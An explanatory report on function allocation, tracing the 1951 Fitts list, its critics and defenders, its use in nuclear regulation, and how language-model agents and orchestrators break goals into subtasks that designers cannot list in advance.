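# Function allocation and the Fitts list when AI agents break down their own tasks

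## What is function allocation, and what does the Fitts list say?

Function allocation is the part of system design in which engineers decide which work goes to people and which goes to machines. It belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, which was called "human engineering" in its early American years. Every system that contains both a person and a machine has an allocation, even if nobody thought about it. For example, a lift with an attendant and a lift with a panel of buttons do the same job but divide it differently.

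De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, date research on function allocation to 1951. The American Air Navigation Development Board was planning new equipment for the airways and wanted a programme of research on the people who would operate it. Ten psychologists spent the summer of 1950 visiting facilities, studying the board's plans and drafting a report. Their work appeared as Fitts (1951), *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, which Paul Fitts of Ohio State University edited and wrote with nine co-authors.

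Nobody knew what the controller of the future would be doing, so Fitts and his co-authors set out four possibilities. Machines might run everything with no operators, or run everything while people watched and stood ready to take over. They might do most of the work and leave certain critical functions to people. Or people might go on making the decisions, much as they did in 1951, with better displays, computers and radio links to help them. The choice affected what the board should build, because a decision to develop a machine usually rests on a belief that it will do the job better, faster or more reliably than a person. The authors found few rules for forming that belief, so they tried to write down in general terms what people and machines were each good at.

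### The eleven statements

The Fitts list, in the summary of the report's third chapter, has six statements about people and five about machines. They are paraphrased below, most with an illustration or a reason from the same chapter.

People surpassed the machines of the day in their ability to:

1. Sense very faint light or sound. The eye can pick up the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night.
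2. Recognise patterns of light or sound. Car owners know their own car from any angle and under any amount of dust.
3. Improvise, and change procedure when the first attempt fails. A machine tries only the kinds of solution that its designer planned for.
4. Store a great deal of information for years and recall the relevant part when they need it.
5. Reason inductively, that is, work from a mass of cases to a new general principle.
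6. Exercise judgement. An experienced controller can handle an emergency unlike any earlier one by drawing on those that resemble it.

Machines surpassed people in their ability to:

1. Respond quickly to a control signal and apply great force smoothly and precisely. In one flight experiment, disoriented pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin correcting the aircraft by instruments.
2. Perform repetitive, routine tasks, with uniform results and no boredom.
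3. Hold information briefly and then erase it completely.
4. Reason deductively, that is, work out what follows from given rules. This includes computation.
5. Do many different things at once. A person can attend properly to about one problem at a time.

The list is also called MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at", an acronym that de Winter and Dodou trace to 1970. They explain that an engineer who took the list literally would automate whatever machines do better and give the rest to the human operator. The 1951 report contains no such rule. Fitts and his co-authors called their comparisons a starting point and said they needed much more specific information to settle the best division of labour.

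The authors had other reservations about the list. Both halves of it refer to "present-day machines", and the authors warned that nobody can foresee what engineers will be able to build. Some of the claims rested on experiments, while others were, in their words, "little better than informed opinions". The wording also varies within the report. The summary at the front counts six advantages for machines, because it separates speed from power, and it has "memory" where the chapter has judgement. The authors also named considerations that the list leaves out: cost, technical feasibility, training, equipment maintenance, the length of a controller's working life, and the loss of skills that an operator seldom uses. For example, a pilot who always relies on automatic landing equipment may become worse at landing by hand.

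The chapter's most emphatic advice is about monitoring, which is not on the list. People grow bored and inattentive when they have little to do, so Fitts and his co-authors urged great caution about any design in which a person watches an automatic system and takes over when it breaks down. They preferred to have machines check people and stop dangerous mistakes, and they wanted human tasks to be active and interesting. An engineer who applied the eleven statements mechanically and gave every routine operation to a machine could easily leave a person in the boring monitoring role the chapter warns against.

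Some later readers have made the report sound harsher on people than it was. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, attribute to Fitts a quoted complaint that industry had perfected its machines and hardly tried to improve the worker. The words are from Dupin, who wrote a mechanics textbook in the early nineteenth century. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, quoted them in his foreword as an example of an outlook that human engineering was replacing with the aim of making machines suit people.

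### The classical procedure

An engineer needs a procedure to get from a list of abilities to a design. Barnes, Williamson and colleagues worked on a US Army training simulation called WARSIM 2000. In *Computer Modeling in Functional Allocation*, they remark that the field has no common method, but that most versions share the same basic steps. The analyst starts from the system's requirements, identifies its tasks, proposes an allocation for each, tests the proposals and hands recommendations to the designers. Getting arriving aircraft onto a runway, one part of air traffic control, illustrates these steps.

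The analyst begins by stating the system's purpose. Fitts and his co-authors reduced air traffic control to two goals, safety and efficiency. They judged efficiency mainly by how fully the airport uses its landing runway, because the runway and the air just around it are the smallest space that every aircraft must occupy at some time.

Next come the functions and tasks. A function is something the system has to accomplish, whoever or whatever does it. Here one function is to take aircraft as they enter the area around the airport, in whatever order and spacing they arrive, and turn them into a regular sequence of landings. Tasks are the smaller pieces of work that carry out the function. The analyst then compares people and machines on each task and assigns it. With the Fitts list as the guide, a simplified version of the result might look like this:

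| Task | Statements that bear on it | Goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out each aircraft on the radar screen | People: faint signals, patterns | Person |
| Work out the shortest safe path for each aircraft | Machines: deduction and computation | Machine |
| Choose the landing order | Machines: deduction. People: judgement | Unclear |
| Check that no two aircraft hold the same block of airspace | Machines: routine work, many things at once | Machine |
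| Deal with an aircraft in an unforeseen emergency | People: improvisation, recall, judgement | Person |

The table is an illustration, but one row closely follows the 1951 report, which used a machine that prevents anyone from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space as an example of machines checking people. The row for choosing the landing order is marked "unclear" because the task is usually a matter of applying rules to speeds and distances, but it calls for judgement when one aircraft is short of fuel and another has a sick passenger. If the analyst splits this row into ordinary and exceptional sequencing, the list gives a clear answer for each. The answer therefore depends on how the analyst divides the task, and the list gives no guidance on that.

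Comparing the performance of people and machines is also only part of function allocation. In *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems*, Price and Pulliam describe a procedure for nuclear power plant control rooms that first assigns the functions for which there is no choice. Some must go to automation because a regulation requires it, because no person could survive where the work happens, or because no person could react in time. Others must go to people, for instance where somebody has to develop a strategy or decide what an event means. The Usability Body of Knowledge, a practitioners' reference, adds ethical constraints and safety to the reasons for keeping a function with people. Only the remaining functions, which Price and Pulliam expect to be a substantial part of the system, are assigned by comparing performance.

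The last step is to design jobs and interfaces around the assignments. The tasks assigned to people must form a job that a person can do and would be willing to do. Price and Pulliam have designers check the human tasks against known limits of perception and reliability, then ask whether the job is coherent, whether the operator will feel supported, and whether the job fits a reasonable structure of authority. If it fails, the designers revise the allocation. The screens and controls also depend on the allocation. *Analyzing Controller Tasks to Define Air Traffic Control System Automation Requirements* (1987) describes the network of tasks for one scenario, a conflict between an aircraft and a block of airspace, under two different allocations, and uses the task analysis to guide the design of the controller's interface.

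Design teams may never have followed the full classical procedure for a whole system. Price and Pulliam report that their firm, BioTechnology, examined the histories of recent American defence projects, where regulations specifically required function allocation as a design step, and found none that had allocated functions systematically across the entire system. The firm was developing its own method, so it had some interest in finding a gap. Still, the classical procedure is better read as a prescription than as a record of what design teams did.

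The procedure produces a static allocation, which is a division of work that designers fix at design time. In the table above, for example, the machine computes paths however busy the day is. Under dynamic allocation, a known task can pass between person and machine while the system is running. The unit of allocation is a piece of work assigned whole to a person or a machine. "Choose the landing order" is one unit, and splitting that row would make it two.

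### Hierarchical task analysis

The units usually come from hierarchical task analysis, a technique that the psychologists John Annett and Keith Duncan developed in Britain in the 1960s, originally for designing training. It is a disciplined form of task decomposition, which means breaking a goal or task into subtasks. The analyst writes the overall goal at the top of a page and, on the next line, the subgoals someone must meet to achieve it. Beside the subgoals, the analyst writes a plan that states their order and the conditions for each. For example, the second subgoal might follow the first, with the third needed only if the second turns up a conflict. The analyst then breaks down each subgoal in the same way, producing a tree.

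An analyst could keep subdividing such a tree forever. "Tell the pilot the new heading" breaks down into choosing the words, pressing the transmit switch, speaking and listening to the reply, and each of those breaks down again. Under Annett and Duncan's stopping rule, the analyst estimates P, the probability that the person will fail at the operation as it stands, and C, the cost of that failure, and stops subdividing when P × C is small enough to accept.

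If a controller gives a wrong heading once in a thousand instructions and the usual result is a two-minute detour, the expected delay is 120 seconds divided by 1,000, or about an eighth of a second per instruction, and the analyst can stop breaking the operation down. If the usual result is two aircraft in the same airspace, the same error rate is intolerable, and the analyst breaks the operation down further to find out whether the error comes from reading the display, choosing the heading or hearing the pilot's reply. Analysts seldom have good figures for error rates or consequences and rely on judgement, but the principle is still to add detail where failure is likely or would have serious consequences.

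The rule is based on the risk of error, but it also determines the size of the candidate units for allocation, because these are the tasks at the bottom of the tree, where the analyst stops. Using the rule for function allocation is awkward because it came from training, where the analyst already knows that a person will do the work. An analyst who has yet to choose between a person and a machine would have to estimate P for both, and might well stop at a different depth for each.

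The analyst first completes the list of tasks, at some level of detail, and only then does anyone assign them. This order matters most for the rest of the subject. A large American study of air traffic management from the 1970s, *Automation Applications in an Advanced Air Traffic Management System*, is arranged in this order. Its second volume, the functional analysis by Mertes, Jenney and Jones (1974), works down through functions and subfunctions to 265 tasks and the flow of information among them. The third volume gives the method for dividing tasks between people and machines.

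Oregon State University's *The Human-Machine System Development Process* cautions that design teams often carry out the steps in a different order or in parallel, and repeat them. Price and Pulliam sort functions first for the whole system, then for subsystems, and then for parts of subsystems, so some functions have been assigned before the analyst breaks others down. But at each level, a designer working outside the system lists the functions before anyone considers who should perform them.

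This first step was hard even with conventional machinery. Barnes and colleagues complain that the information available early in a design is too general to yield detailed tasks, so human-factors engineers have to predict what the tasks will be. For WARSIM 2000, they started from the tasks of the older simulation it would replace, concentrated on the important ones, and let the team add, drop or change tasks as the analysis went on. They advise against using this method where no comparable predecessor exists.

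### Language-model agents

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce further text. A language-model agent is a language model that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, using tools and reading the results. A person states the goal in ordinary words, such as "Find out why last month's payments do not match our invoices, and correct the records." The model produces text that specifies an action, such as opening the payments file. Ordinary software around the model carries out the action and adds the result, usually called an observation, to the text that the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer, or until a person or a preset limit stops it. The tools are programs the designers have connected, such as a search engine, a database, an email account or a system for running code.

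During this loop, the model breaks the goal into subtasks. It may list them all at the start or write only the next step each time, and an observation can change either. For example, if the payments file contains two customers with the same name, finding out which of them paid becomes a new subtask that wasn't planned at the start. In larger systems, one agent acts as an orchestrator that writes the subtasks and assigns them to other agents, tools or people.

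The human-factors engineers quoted above were not writing about such systems, so the comparison with their procedure is an inference, though a fairly direct one. An engineer who designs the payments agent can state its goal and choose its tools, as the classical procedure requires, and can foresee some of the tasks because reconciling accounts is an old job. But the engineer cannot fill in the left-hand column of a table like the one for the runway and be confident that it is complete, because the agent adds the remaining rows while it works. Function allocation is meant to settle questions such as whether a clerk or the agent should establish which customer paid. Here that question comes up after the file is open, and unless the designers have arranged something else, the agent that wrote the subtask also does it.

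## Why was the list criticised, and why is it still used?

Critics made the main objections to the Fitts list decades before language-model agents existed, with ordinary machinery in mind. Some rejected the comparison between people and machines, and others thought engineers would never have the information they needed to make it. Each objection has had a reply, though several replies defend only part of the method.

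### Comparing people with machines

In 1963, Nehemiah Jordan accepted the facts in every existing version of the list as correct but objected to the comparison itself. To compare a controller with a computer, an engineer has to describe the controller's work in terms that fit both, and those tend to be machine terms, such as speed, capacity and error rate. A description precise enough for the comparison is nearly a specification for a machine that does the work. Jordan concluded that the more comparable people become to machines, the easier they are to replace, and that an engineer who follows this logic ends up designing a system without people. He preferred to treat the two as complementary, with people providing the flexibility that machines lack and machines providing the consistency that people lack.

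Fitts had noticed the same problem a year earlier, in 1962. He reasoned that if psychologists understand how a person performs a function, they have a mathematical model of it, and engineers should be able to build a device from that model. A function that machines still perform badly is therefore one that psychologists do not yet understand.

De Winter and Dodou answer that the paradox does not apply to the 1951 list, because the list credits people with abilities that nobody could then describe mechanically, such as inductive reasoning. This answer is weaker now than it would have been in 1951 because, as they note, machine learning has brought inductive reasoning to computers. Each advance of this kind shortens the human half of the list, much as Jordan feared. But Jordan's alternative also leaves the engineer with a problem, because knowing that a controller and a computer complement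 each other does not settle which of them should check that two aircraft never hold the same block of airspace.

### Missing data and missing tasks

Harold Price, who also worked on the control-room procedure described earlier, raised a more practical difficulty in 1985. Assigning a task to the better performer requires performance figures for both the person and the machine on the same task in the same conditions, and for most tasks nobody has them. An engineer planning the runway system would need to know how often a controller picks a poor landing order in fog, and how often a program that nobody has written yet would do so. Price also pointed out that the list gives no guidance on tasks that both do well or that neither does well. He still supported allocation, and proposed a five-step procedure with four main rules for reaching a hypothetical allocation.

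Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role of Automation*, recommend collecting the data in simplified control-room simulators, where large numbers of non-experts can try out different allocations cheaply. Their review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also shows that little has been measured. Of 123 works published after 1983, 39% offered purely qualitative methods and 24% quantitative ones, with most of the rest mixing the two, and the quantitative methods were not significantly newer. To make the simulators usable by non-experts, researchers kept to tasks that depend on practised skills or set rules, so there is least data on tasks that call for judgement, where an engineer most needs help with the allocation.

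Hancock and Scallen (1996) questioned an earlier step, describing the tasks. They called the allocation problem "chronically underspecified", meaning that at no point in a design does anyone know enough about the situation to describe every task in the list's terms and allocate it. In the runway example, the analyst wrote one row for choosing the landing order and then had to think of the sick passenger and the aircraft short of fuel. It is not obvious when the table would be complete.

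De Winter and Dodou reply that no useful model includes everything. They point to more detailed allocation models that work only in narrow settings. One controlled the delay between messages to a car driver, using a workload estimate that accounted for the driver's age, the car's speed and the curve of the road. They doubt that its calculations would hold up outside a laboratory. This is a fair answer to critics who want the list to include fatigue, cost or job satisfaction, since leaving one of those out only makes an assignment less accurate. It is a weaker answer to Hancock and Scallen, because a task missing from the table gets no assignment at all, and whoever is there when it comes up has to deal with it.

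### When automation changes the work

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, attack the assumption that a task stays the same when a machine takes it over, which Sarter and colleagues had named the substitution myth in 1997. Suppose that engineers give an air traffic controller a program that works out the shortest safe path for each aircraft. In the table, only one row moves from the person to the machine. But a controller who no longer works out the paths has less reason to keep track of where every aircraft is going. The controller also has new work, such as learning when to distrust the program, and may be slower to understand an emergency. Dekker and Woods argue that the important effects of automation are such changes in how people work, which a count of who does what cannot show. Instead of asking how to allocate tasks between people and machines, they would ask,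 "How do we make them get along together?"

De Winter and Dodou reply, in part, that Fitts and his co-authors knew this. Besides the warnings about monitoring and lost skills, Fitts and his co-authors wrote in the 1951 report that a person cannot make intelligent decisions in an emergency without having understood the traffic picture shortly before it. The critics overlooked these passages. But de Winter and Dodou also concede that such effects are not in the list, so an engineer who works only from the eleven statements has no place to record them.

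Gavan Lintern gave a more practical reply, arguing that people who abandon function allocation cannot expect engineers to take them seriously, because engineers still have to decide who does what. Even in a design where the program and the controller cooperate well, somebody must decide which of them issues the new heading. De Winter and Dodou add that theories of human–machine cooperation are hard to test and offer no explicit guidance on whether to automate a given function.

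Lintern convincingly defends asking which tasks should go to people and which to machines, but his argument doesn't support the assumption that Dekker and Woods attacked, which is that a machine can take over one task without changing the others. An engineer who gives path-finding to the program has made an allocation, and should then expect the controller's remaining tasks to change and review the rest of the table.

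### The list as a theory

De Winter and Dodou defend the list mainly by proposing to treat it as a scientific theory, whose purpose is to explain or predict which functions engineers automate. They start from Fuld's (2000) remark that function allocation is a useful theory but not a practical method. They then judge the list by six criteria that cognitive scientists use for their own models.

Its assumptions are plausible, they argue, because the main reason to automate a job is that a machine does it better. It has explanatory adequacy because its eleven statements are consistent with one another and with what psychologists knew about human limits. It is also easy to interpret and simple. They found only two simpler formulations, one of which leaves the big picture to people and the details to computers. They claim descriptive adequacy because the list matches the systems engineers have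 built. In aircraft and similar systems, machines usually collect the data and run the automatic controls, while operators diagnose, plan and decide. For generalisability, or how well a theory predicts new cases, they point out that people still had the same broad role sixty years after the list was published.

The descriptive evidence is less independent than it looks. A 1997 review by Older and colleagues, which drew on practitioners' opinions, found that the Fitts list and its variants were still the most widely used allocation technique. Some systems may therefore match the list because their designers consulted it. Generalisability is the easiest of the six criteria to challenge because it depends on what machines cannot yet do. De Winter and Dodou supported it in 2011 partly by noting that the 1960s promises of strong artificial intelligence remained unfulfilled, and they acknowledged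 that some of the eleven statements might no longer be fully valid.

De Winter and Dodou also accept a drawback of this defence. If the list describes decisions that engineers have already made, it is not meant to guide the next one, and its use as a guide is what Jordan, Price and the others were attacking.

Fitts himself criticised the list. In 1962 he wrote that he had fallen into a trap by trying to make one, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". Even so, no successor is as brief, and a designer who needs a starting point can read the list in a minute. Later methods have not made it redundant either. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, complained that engineers had made little progress in balancing functions between people and computers more than 60 years after recognising the problem.

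### A test with a robot arm

Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) tested the list in an experiment, reported in *Fitts' List Revisited*. Their task imitated blending, in which a worker smooths damage off a surface such as an aircraft fan blade. Each of the 26 participants held handlebars on a robot arm, which carried a tool above a flat screen. The screen showed damage as black rectangles. Pressing the tool on a rectangle removed the damage, and pressing harder removed it faster, up to a limit. Pressing on a clean area created new damage, which the researchers called overblending.

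The task has two functions, steering the tool to the right position and pressing it down with the right force. Every participant did five trials of each of the four ways to divide these functions between person and robot. When the robot did both, the participant supervised and pressed a button if the robot strayed off the damage. The researchers had programmed it to stray at fixed points. Mol and colleagues predicted from the Fitts list that the person should steer, which takes perception and adaptability, and the robot should press, which takes steady force.

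| Who steers | Who presses | Median time (seconds) | Median overblending (points) | Mean usefulness rating (−2 to 2) | Median frustration (0 to 100) | Median sense of own autonomy (1 to 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 110 | 0 | 0.18 | 24 | 20.5 |
| Person | Robot | 113 | 21 | 1.04 | 29 | 18.5 |
| Robot | Person | 109 | 12,368 | −0.01 | 66 | 6.5 |
| Robot | Robot | 91 | 5,269 | 0.66 | 10 | 4.5 |

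A fully damaged pixel counts for 100 points, so the worst median equals about 124 fully damaged pixels. The division that follows the list did better than its reverse on overblending, usefulness, satisfaction, frustration and physical demand, with no significant difference in time. It made the job less tiring than working by hand, and participants liked it more, but they were no faster or more accurate.

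The robot working alone was fastest, as the researchers had tuned it to be, and participants rated it second for usefulness and satisfaction even though it left them with the least autonomy. Mol and colleagues also say this arrangement had the least overblending, but that seems inconsistent with their medians, which were lower for both arrangements in which the person steered.

The results also lend some support to Dekker and Woods. When participants both pressed and steered, their median overblending was zero. When they pressed while the robot steered, it was over 12,000, although with this many comparisons the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Mol and colleagues suspect that participants struggled to match their force to a path they had not chosen. If so, pressing was a different task when the robot steered, and nobody could have judged how good people are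 at pressing without knowing who was steering.

The researchers themselves list several limits, including short sessions, an abstract laboratory task and a sample with only four women. More important for this report, the experimenters fixed the two functions before anyone touched the robot. The equations that control such an arm treat motion and force separately, so the split was natural, and neither the participants nor the robot could add a third function. The experiment supports using the list to choose among allocations of known functions, but it offers no evidence about how to find those functions.

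### Function allocation in nuclear regulation

Nuclear regulators still require function allocation. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, the section *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* applies to anyone seeking to operate a commercial plant under Part 53, a framework meant to cover any reactor technology. As of July 2026, it required applicants to submit two linked analyses. A functional requirements analysis shows how the plant satisfies its safety functions, and a function allocation describes how the design assigns those functions. A companion section, *Design requirements*, requires applicants to use both in designing the plant.

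Under the rule, applicants may assign a safety function not only to human action or automation but also to active or passive safety features, or to the inherent characteristics of the reactor. A passive feature might use gravity instead of a pump to move cooling water. An inherent characteristic is a physical property, such as the tendency of a nuclear reaction to slow as the reactor heats up.

Dickerson and colleagues illustrate such a mixture with a ruptured steam generator tube. The reactor should shut down automatically, with the operator as a backup. The operator then follows a written procedure to isolate the damaged generator, while natural circulation keeps water moving over the fuel. The Fitts list doesn't help with assigning that last function, because natural circulation is neither a person nor a machine in the usual sense.

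The Commission's staff judge applications with a guide, the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012). One of its twelve elements covers functional requirements analysis and function allocation. To meet this requirement, for example, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries (2014) prepared a *Functional Requirements Analysis and Function Allocation Implementation Plan* for the American licensing review of one of its reactor designs. According to Dickerson and colleagues, the guide's main technical basis for function allocation dates from 1983, and it is increasingly unclear whether those methods suit modern control rooms.

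The rules require an allocation but do not prescribe the Fitts list as the method. The list still has influence, however. Dickerson and colleagues found that few works after 1983 cited it explicitly, but nearly all of those that discussed keeping people involved recommended that people keep authority over decisions and machines do the routine work.

Nuclear power also suits the classical procedure unusually well, though this is an inference, not the regulators' claim. Engineers know what a reactor must do to stay safe, such as stop the chain reaction and carry away heat, long before they decide whether people or machines will do it. An applicant can therefore write the list of safety functions that the regulation requires.

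### The eleven statements in 2026

Doubts about the list's entries predate language models. De Winter and Hancock (2015), in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, reported that people considered machines of their own time superior to humans at detection, perception and long-term memory, which the list assigns to people. This finding reflects opinion rather than measured performance.

Measurements have since become plentiful. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, collected results from tests that compared AI systems with a human baseline. They conclude that the systems have overtaken experts on a growing range of bounded, well-specified tasks, including graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise reports that some systems match or exceed human baselines on particular types of task.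 Margondai and colleagues still see humans as better at long tasks that demand high reliability, unfamiliar problems, knowing when they are wrong, learning from few examples and physical action. Much of their evidence for this comes from systems of 2025 or earlier, so the gaps had probably narrowed by late 2026.

The verdicts below are inferences from this evidence and from how ordinary software works.

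| The 1951 statement | Does it hold in 2026? |
|---|---|
| People: faint signals | Doubtful. Opinion already favoured machines in 2015. |
| People: patterns | Not in general. Computers could beat people at some face-recognition and lip-reading tasks before 2011. |
| People: improvisation | Unsettled. Agents can change a plan that fails, and the tests that favoured people used older systems. |
| People: long-term memory | Not for storage. People are still better at continuing to learn from experience. |
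| People: induction | Not as written. People need far fewer examples. |
| People: judgement | Partly. AI systems do well on some expert cases but are often overconfident. |
| Machines: speed and force | Yes for conventional machinery. Robots remain poor at household work. |
| Machines: uniform routine work | Yes for conventional software. Language-model agents vary from one run to the next. |
| Machines: brief storage and erasure | Yes for ordinary software. |
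| Machines: deduction and computation | Yes, and language models can pass calculations to other programs. |
| Machines: many things at once | Yes. Software can run many copies of an agent together. |

A plain yes or no about whether machines can do a task can mislead, and induction is an example. The 1951 report said that nobody had built a machine that reasons inductively, which machine learning has since made false. But Margondai and colleagues note that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. An engineer might reasonably give a pattern-finding task to a machine if there are millions of past invoices to learn from, but might not if there are only six.

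The evidence on judgement also needs careful reading. In one study that Margondai and colleagues describe, an AI system correctly diagnosed 80 to 85.5% of 304 difficult published medical cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. However, the physicians were generalists who could not search for information or consult colleagues, and the company that ran the study was testing its own system. Other studies found that language models expressed high confidence whether or not they were right. This is a problem for function allocation because an agent has to recognise the limits of its competence before it can hand a task to someone better.

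Critics seldom mention that the machine half of the list has aged too. Fitts and his co-authors praised machines for uniform results, which language-model agents do not reliably provide. Margondai and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, a 2025 test in which models ran a simple simulated business over a long period. Every model had some runs in which it failed and never recovered, and results varied widely between runs. Newer systems may do better, but an engineer who gave an agent a routine task because of the 1951 list would be expecting uniform results that the list attributed to a different kind of machine.

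Even an accurate entry may hold only for tasks of a certain size. Margondai and colleagues report a comparison on research-engineering problems in which AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when the time limit was two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the agents when it was 32 hours. Those agents are now old, but the reversal is still relevant to anyone writing a modern list. Whether people or agents were better at research engineering depended on the size of the task being assigned, so an engineer would need to choose the unit of allocation before consulting the list.

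### Out-of-date entries and unlisted tasks

Someone who calls the Fitts list obsolete may mean that its entries are out of date, or that nobody can list the tasks beforehand. AI has made both problems more pressing, so they are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies.

A new list could replace the out-of-date entries, and researchers have already written alternatives. Clark, in *A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym*, summarises the "un-Fitts list" that Hoffman, Feltovich, Ford and Woods published in 2002. It starts from what machines need people for, such as keeping them aligned to the context and stabilising them when the world changes. It describes machines as having little sensitivity to context, so it may also need revision. A list for 2026 would probably need separate columns for conventional software and language-model agents, conditions on many of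 its entries, and frequent retesting. This would be laborious but possible, and it would partly meet Price's objection because every entry would come with performance data.

Revising the entries would not supply the missing tasks. Suppose the new list stated, correctly and with good evidence, that clerks are better than agents at telling apart two customers with the same name. The engineer designing the payments agent would still have no row for that subtask. The entry could help only if a person or program consulted it when the agent found the duplicate. That would differ from the classical procedure, in which the engineer finishes using the list before the system runs.

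Dickerson and colleagues' own proposal deals with one complaint but leaves the other. They suggest that the traditional comparison may no longer have a role, because more and more tasks suit either a person or a machine. Instead, they want designers to examine the full "universe of actions" without presupposing who or what will do each one. Designers would then allocate the actions according to the capabilities, limits and spare capacity of everyone and everything available. This would cope well with machines that keep improving, but it still begins with a complete set of actions. The designers of a nuclear plant can come close to listing them all, because physics and written procedures limit what has to happen. The payments agent writes some of its subtasks after it has started work, so its designers cannot list the full set beforehand.

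## What changes when the machine defines the subtasks?

The payments agent's extra subtask, finding out which of two customers paid, is typical of how such systems work. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) note in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* that recent definitions of an AI agent mainly add the condition that it can break a complex task into subtasks and carry them out with limited supervision. In their description, a person supplies the initial task, clarifies it when necessary and authorises any actions that need approval. The person does not write the list of tasks, which was the analyst's first job in the classical procedure.

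### How agents break down work

The simplest method, which *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) calls plan-and-execute, is to write a whole plan first and then follow it. One language model, the planner, writes a list of steps, and another, the executor, carries them out. In the paper's example, an agent in a simulated household has to put a clean mug on a desk. The plan might be to find a mug, clean it and put it on the desk. But the mug could be in plain sight or in an obscure cupboard, and the planner has no information about which. If the executor can't find it, the whole task fails, because the plan includes no alternative.

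Prasad and colleagues' own method splits a task only when the executor fails at it. An ordinary program first gives the executor the whole task. If the executor outputs "task failed", the planner breaks the task into a few steps, typically three to five, and the program treats each step the same way, down to a preset depth. The planner also states whether all the steps must succeed or any one is enough. For example, "find a mug" becomes "find a mug on the countertop" or, failing that, "find a mug in the cabinet".

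They tested this with GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model. In a simulated online shop, their method succeeded on 44% of tasks, against 17% for plan-and-execute and 32% for an agent that chose one action at a time without writing a separate plan. In a game about crafting objects from recipes, the figures were 52%, 27% and 19%, in the same order. So a fixed plan was worse than no plan in the shop but better in the game.

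The method also makes the list of subtasks depend on who is doing the work. If the executor finds the mug on its first attempt, the planner never writes the countertop and cabinet subtasks. This resembles Annett and Duncan's stopping rule, except that their analyst estimates the probability of failure beforehand and considers its consequences. The program waits for a failure and ignores the consequences, which is harmless when the task is finding a simulated mug but could do harm if the failed step sent a payment demand to the wrong customer.

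Larger systems use an orchestrator. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead agent plans the research, creates subagents to search for different parts of it, reads their results and creates more subagents if necessary. Its engineers chose this design because they found the steps of open-ended research very difficult to predict. At first the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The engineers concluded that every subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries.

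They also wrote rules about how much effort to use, because early versions had sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. The rules suggest one agent for finding a simple fact, two to four for a comparison and more than ten for complex research. People therefore still influence how such a system divides its work, but through general instructions written before they see any subtasks.

*Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026) presents an orchestrator for agents that operate ordinary desktop software and websites. Its "manager" writes a graph in which each node is a subtask and each link shows that one subtask needs the result of another. Up to four subagents work at once, each on its own simulated computer. When one finishes, the manager receives its answer and latest screenshots, and can then add or remove subtasks, rewrite their instructions or cancel one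 that is running. Koh and colleagues treat the initial graph as a best guess because an agent sees only part of a computer's state at any moment. For example, a website may turn out to block the search that the plan relied on.

### Agent-Oriented Planning

Li, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Oriented Planning in Multi-Agent Systems*, go further than most in specifying what makes a good subtask. Their orchestrator, which they call a meta-agent, has four agents available: one searches the web, one writes and runs code, one reasons through mathematics, and one answers from common sense. The meta-agent receives the user's question and a short description of each agent, then lists the subtasks. For each subtask, it gives the chosen agent, the reason for the choice, and any earlier subtasks whose results are needed.

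The meta-agent writes the subtasks and assigns them in a single pass, whereas the classical procedure treats these as two separate steps. Li and colleagues had been inclined to separate them too, but their experiments went better when they combined them.

One of their examples shows that combining the steps can help because the right way to divide a question depends on which agents are available. A user asks how much tin, mixed with 100 kg of copper, would lower the mixture's melting point to 800 °C. If the meta-agent starts with the obvious subtask, "determine the melting point of tin and copper", the agent that receives it may return only the figure for copper, because the request covers two things at once. The meta-agent should therefore write a separate subtask for each metal. If another agent could reliably answer both parts together, one subtask would be enough.

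Li and colleagues set three criteria:

- **Solvability:** at least one agent can resolve each subtask completely and independently.
- **Completeness:** the subtasks together contain all the necessary information from the original question. If the question is how many 300-passenger planes would carry 1% of New York's population, some subtask has to mention the 300.
- **Non-redundancy:** no subtask duplicates another or is irrelevant to the question.

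In early experiments, the meta-agent was instructed to meet these criteria, but its plans still had missing or redundant material for more than 15% of questions. Li and colleagues therefore treat the first plan as a draft and check it in two ways. In one, a "detector", which is a language model with its own instructions, compares the subtasks with the original question and suggests corrections for anything missing or repeated.

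The other check is for solvability. Li and colleagues trained a small program, the reward model, to predict how well an agent will answer from the text of the subtask and the agent's description. This avoids sending every subtask to every agent and comparing the answers, which would take m × n calls for a single plan with m subtasks and n agents. To get training data, they sent sample subtasks to half of the agents and had a language model score the answers for correctness, relevance and completeness.

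What happens next depends on the predicted score:

| Prediction | What the system does |
|---|---|
| The chosen agent's score is high | Accepts the assignment |
| Every agent's score is very low | Has the meta-agent replan the subtask |
| The assignment looks reasonable but unreliable, and an agent has completed a similar subtask before | Rewords the subtask to resemble the earlier one |
| The assignment looks reasonable but unreliable, and no agent has completed a similar subtask | Splits the subtask further |

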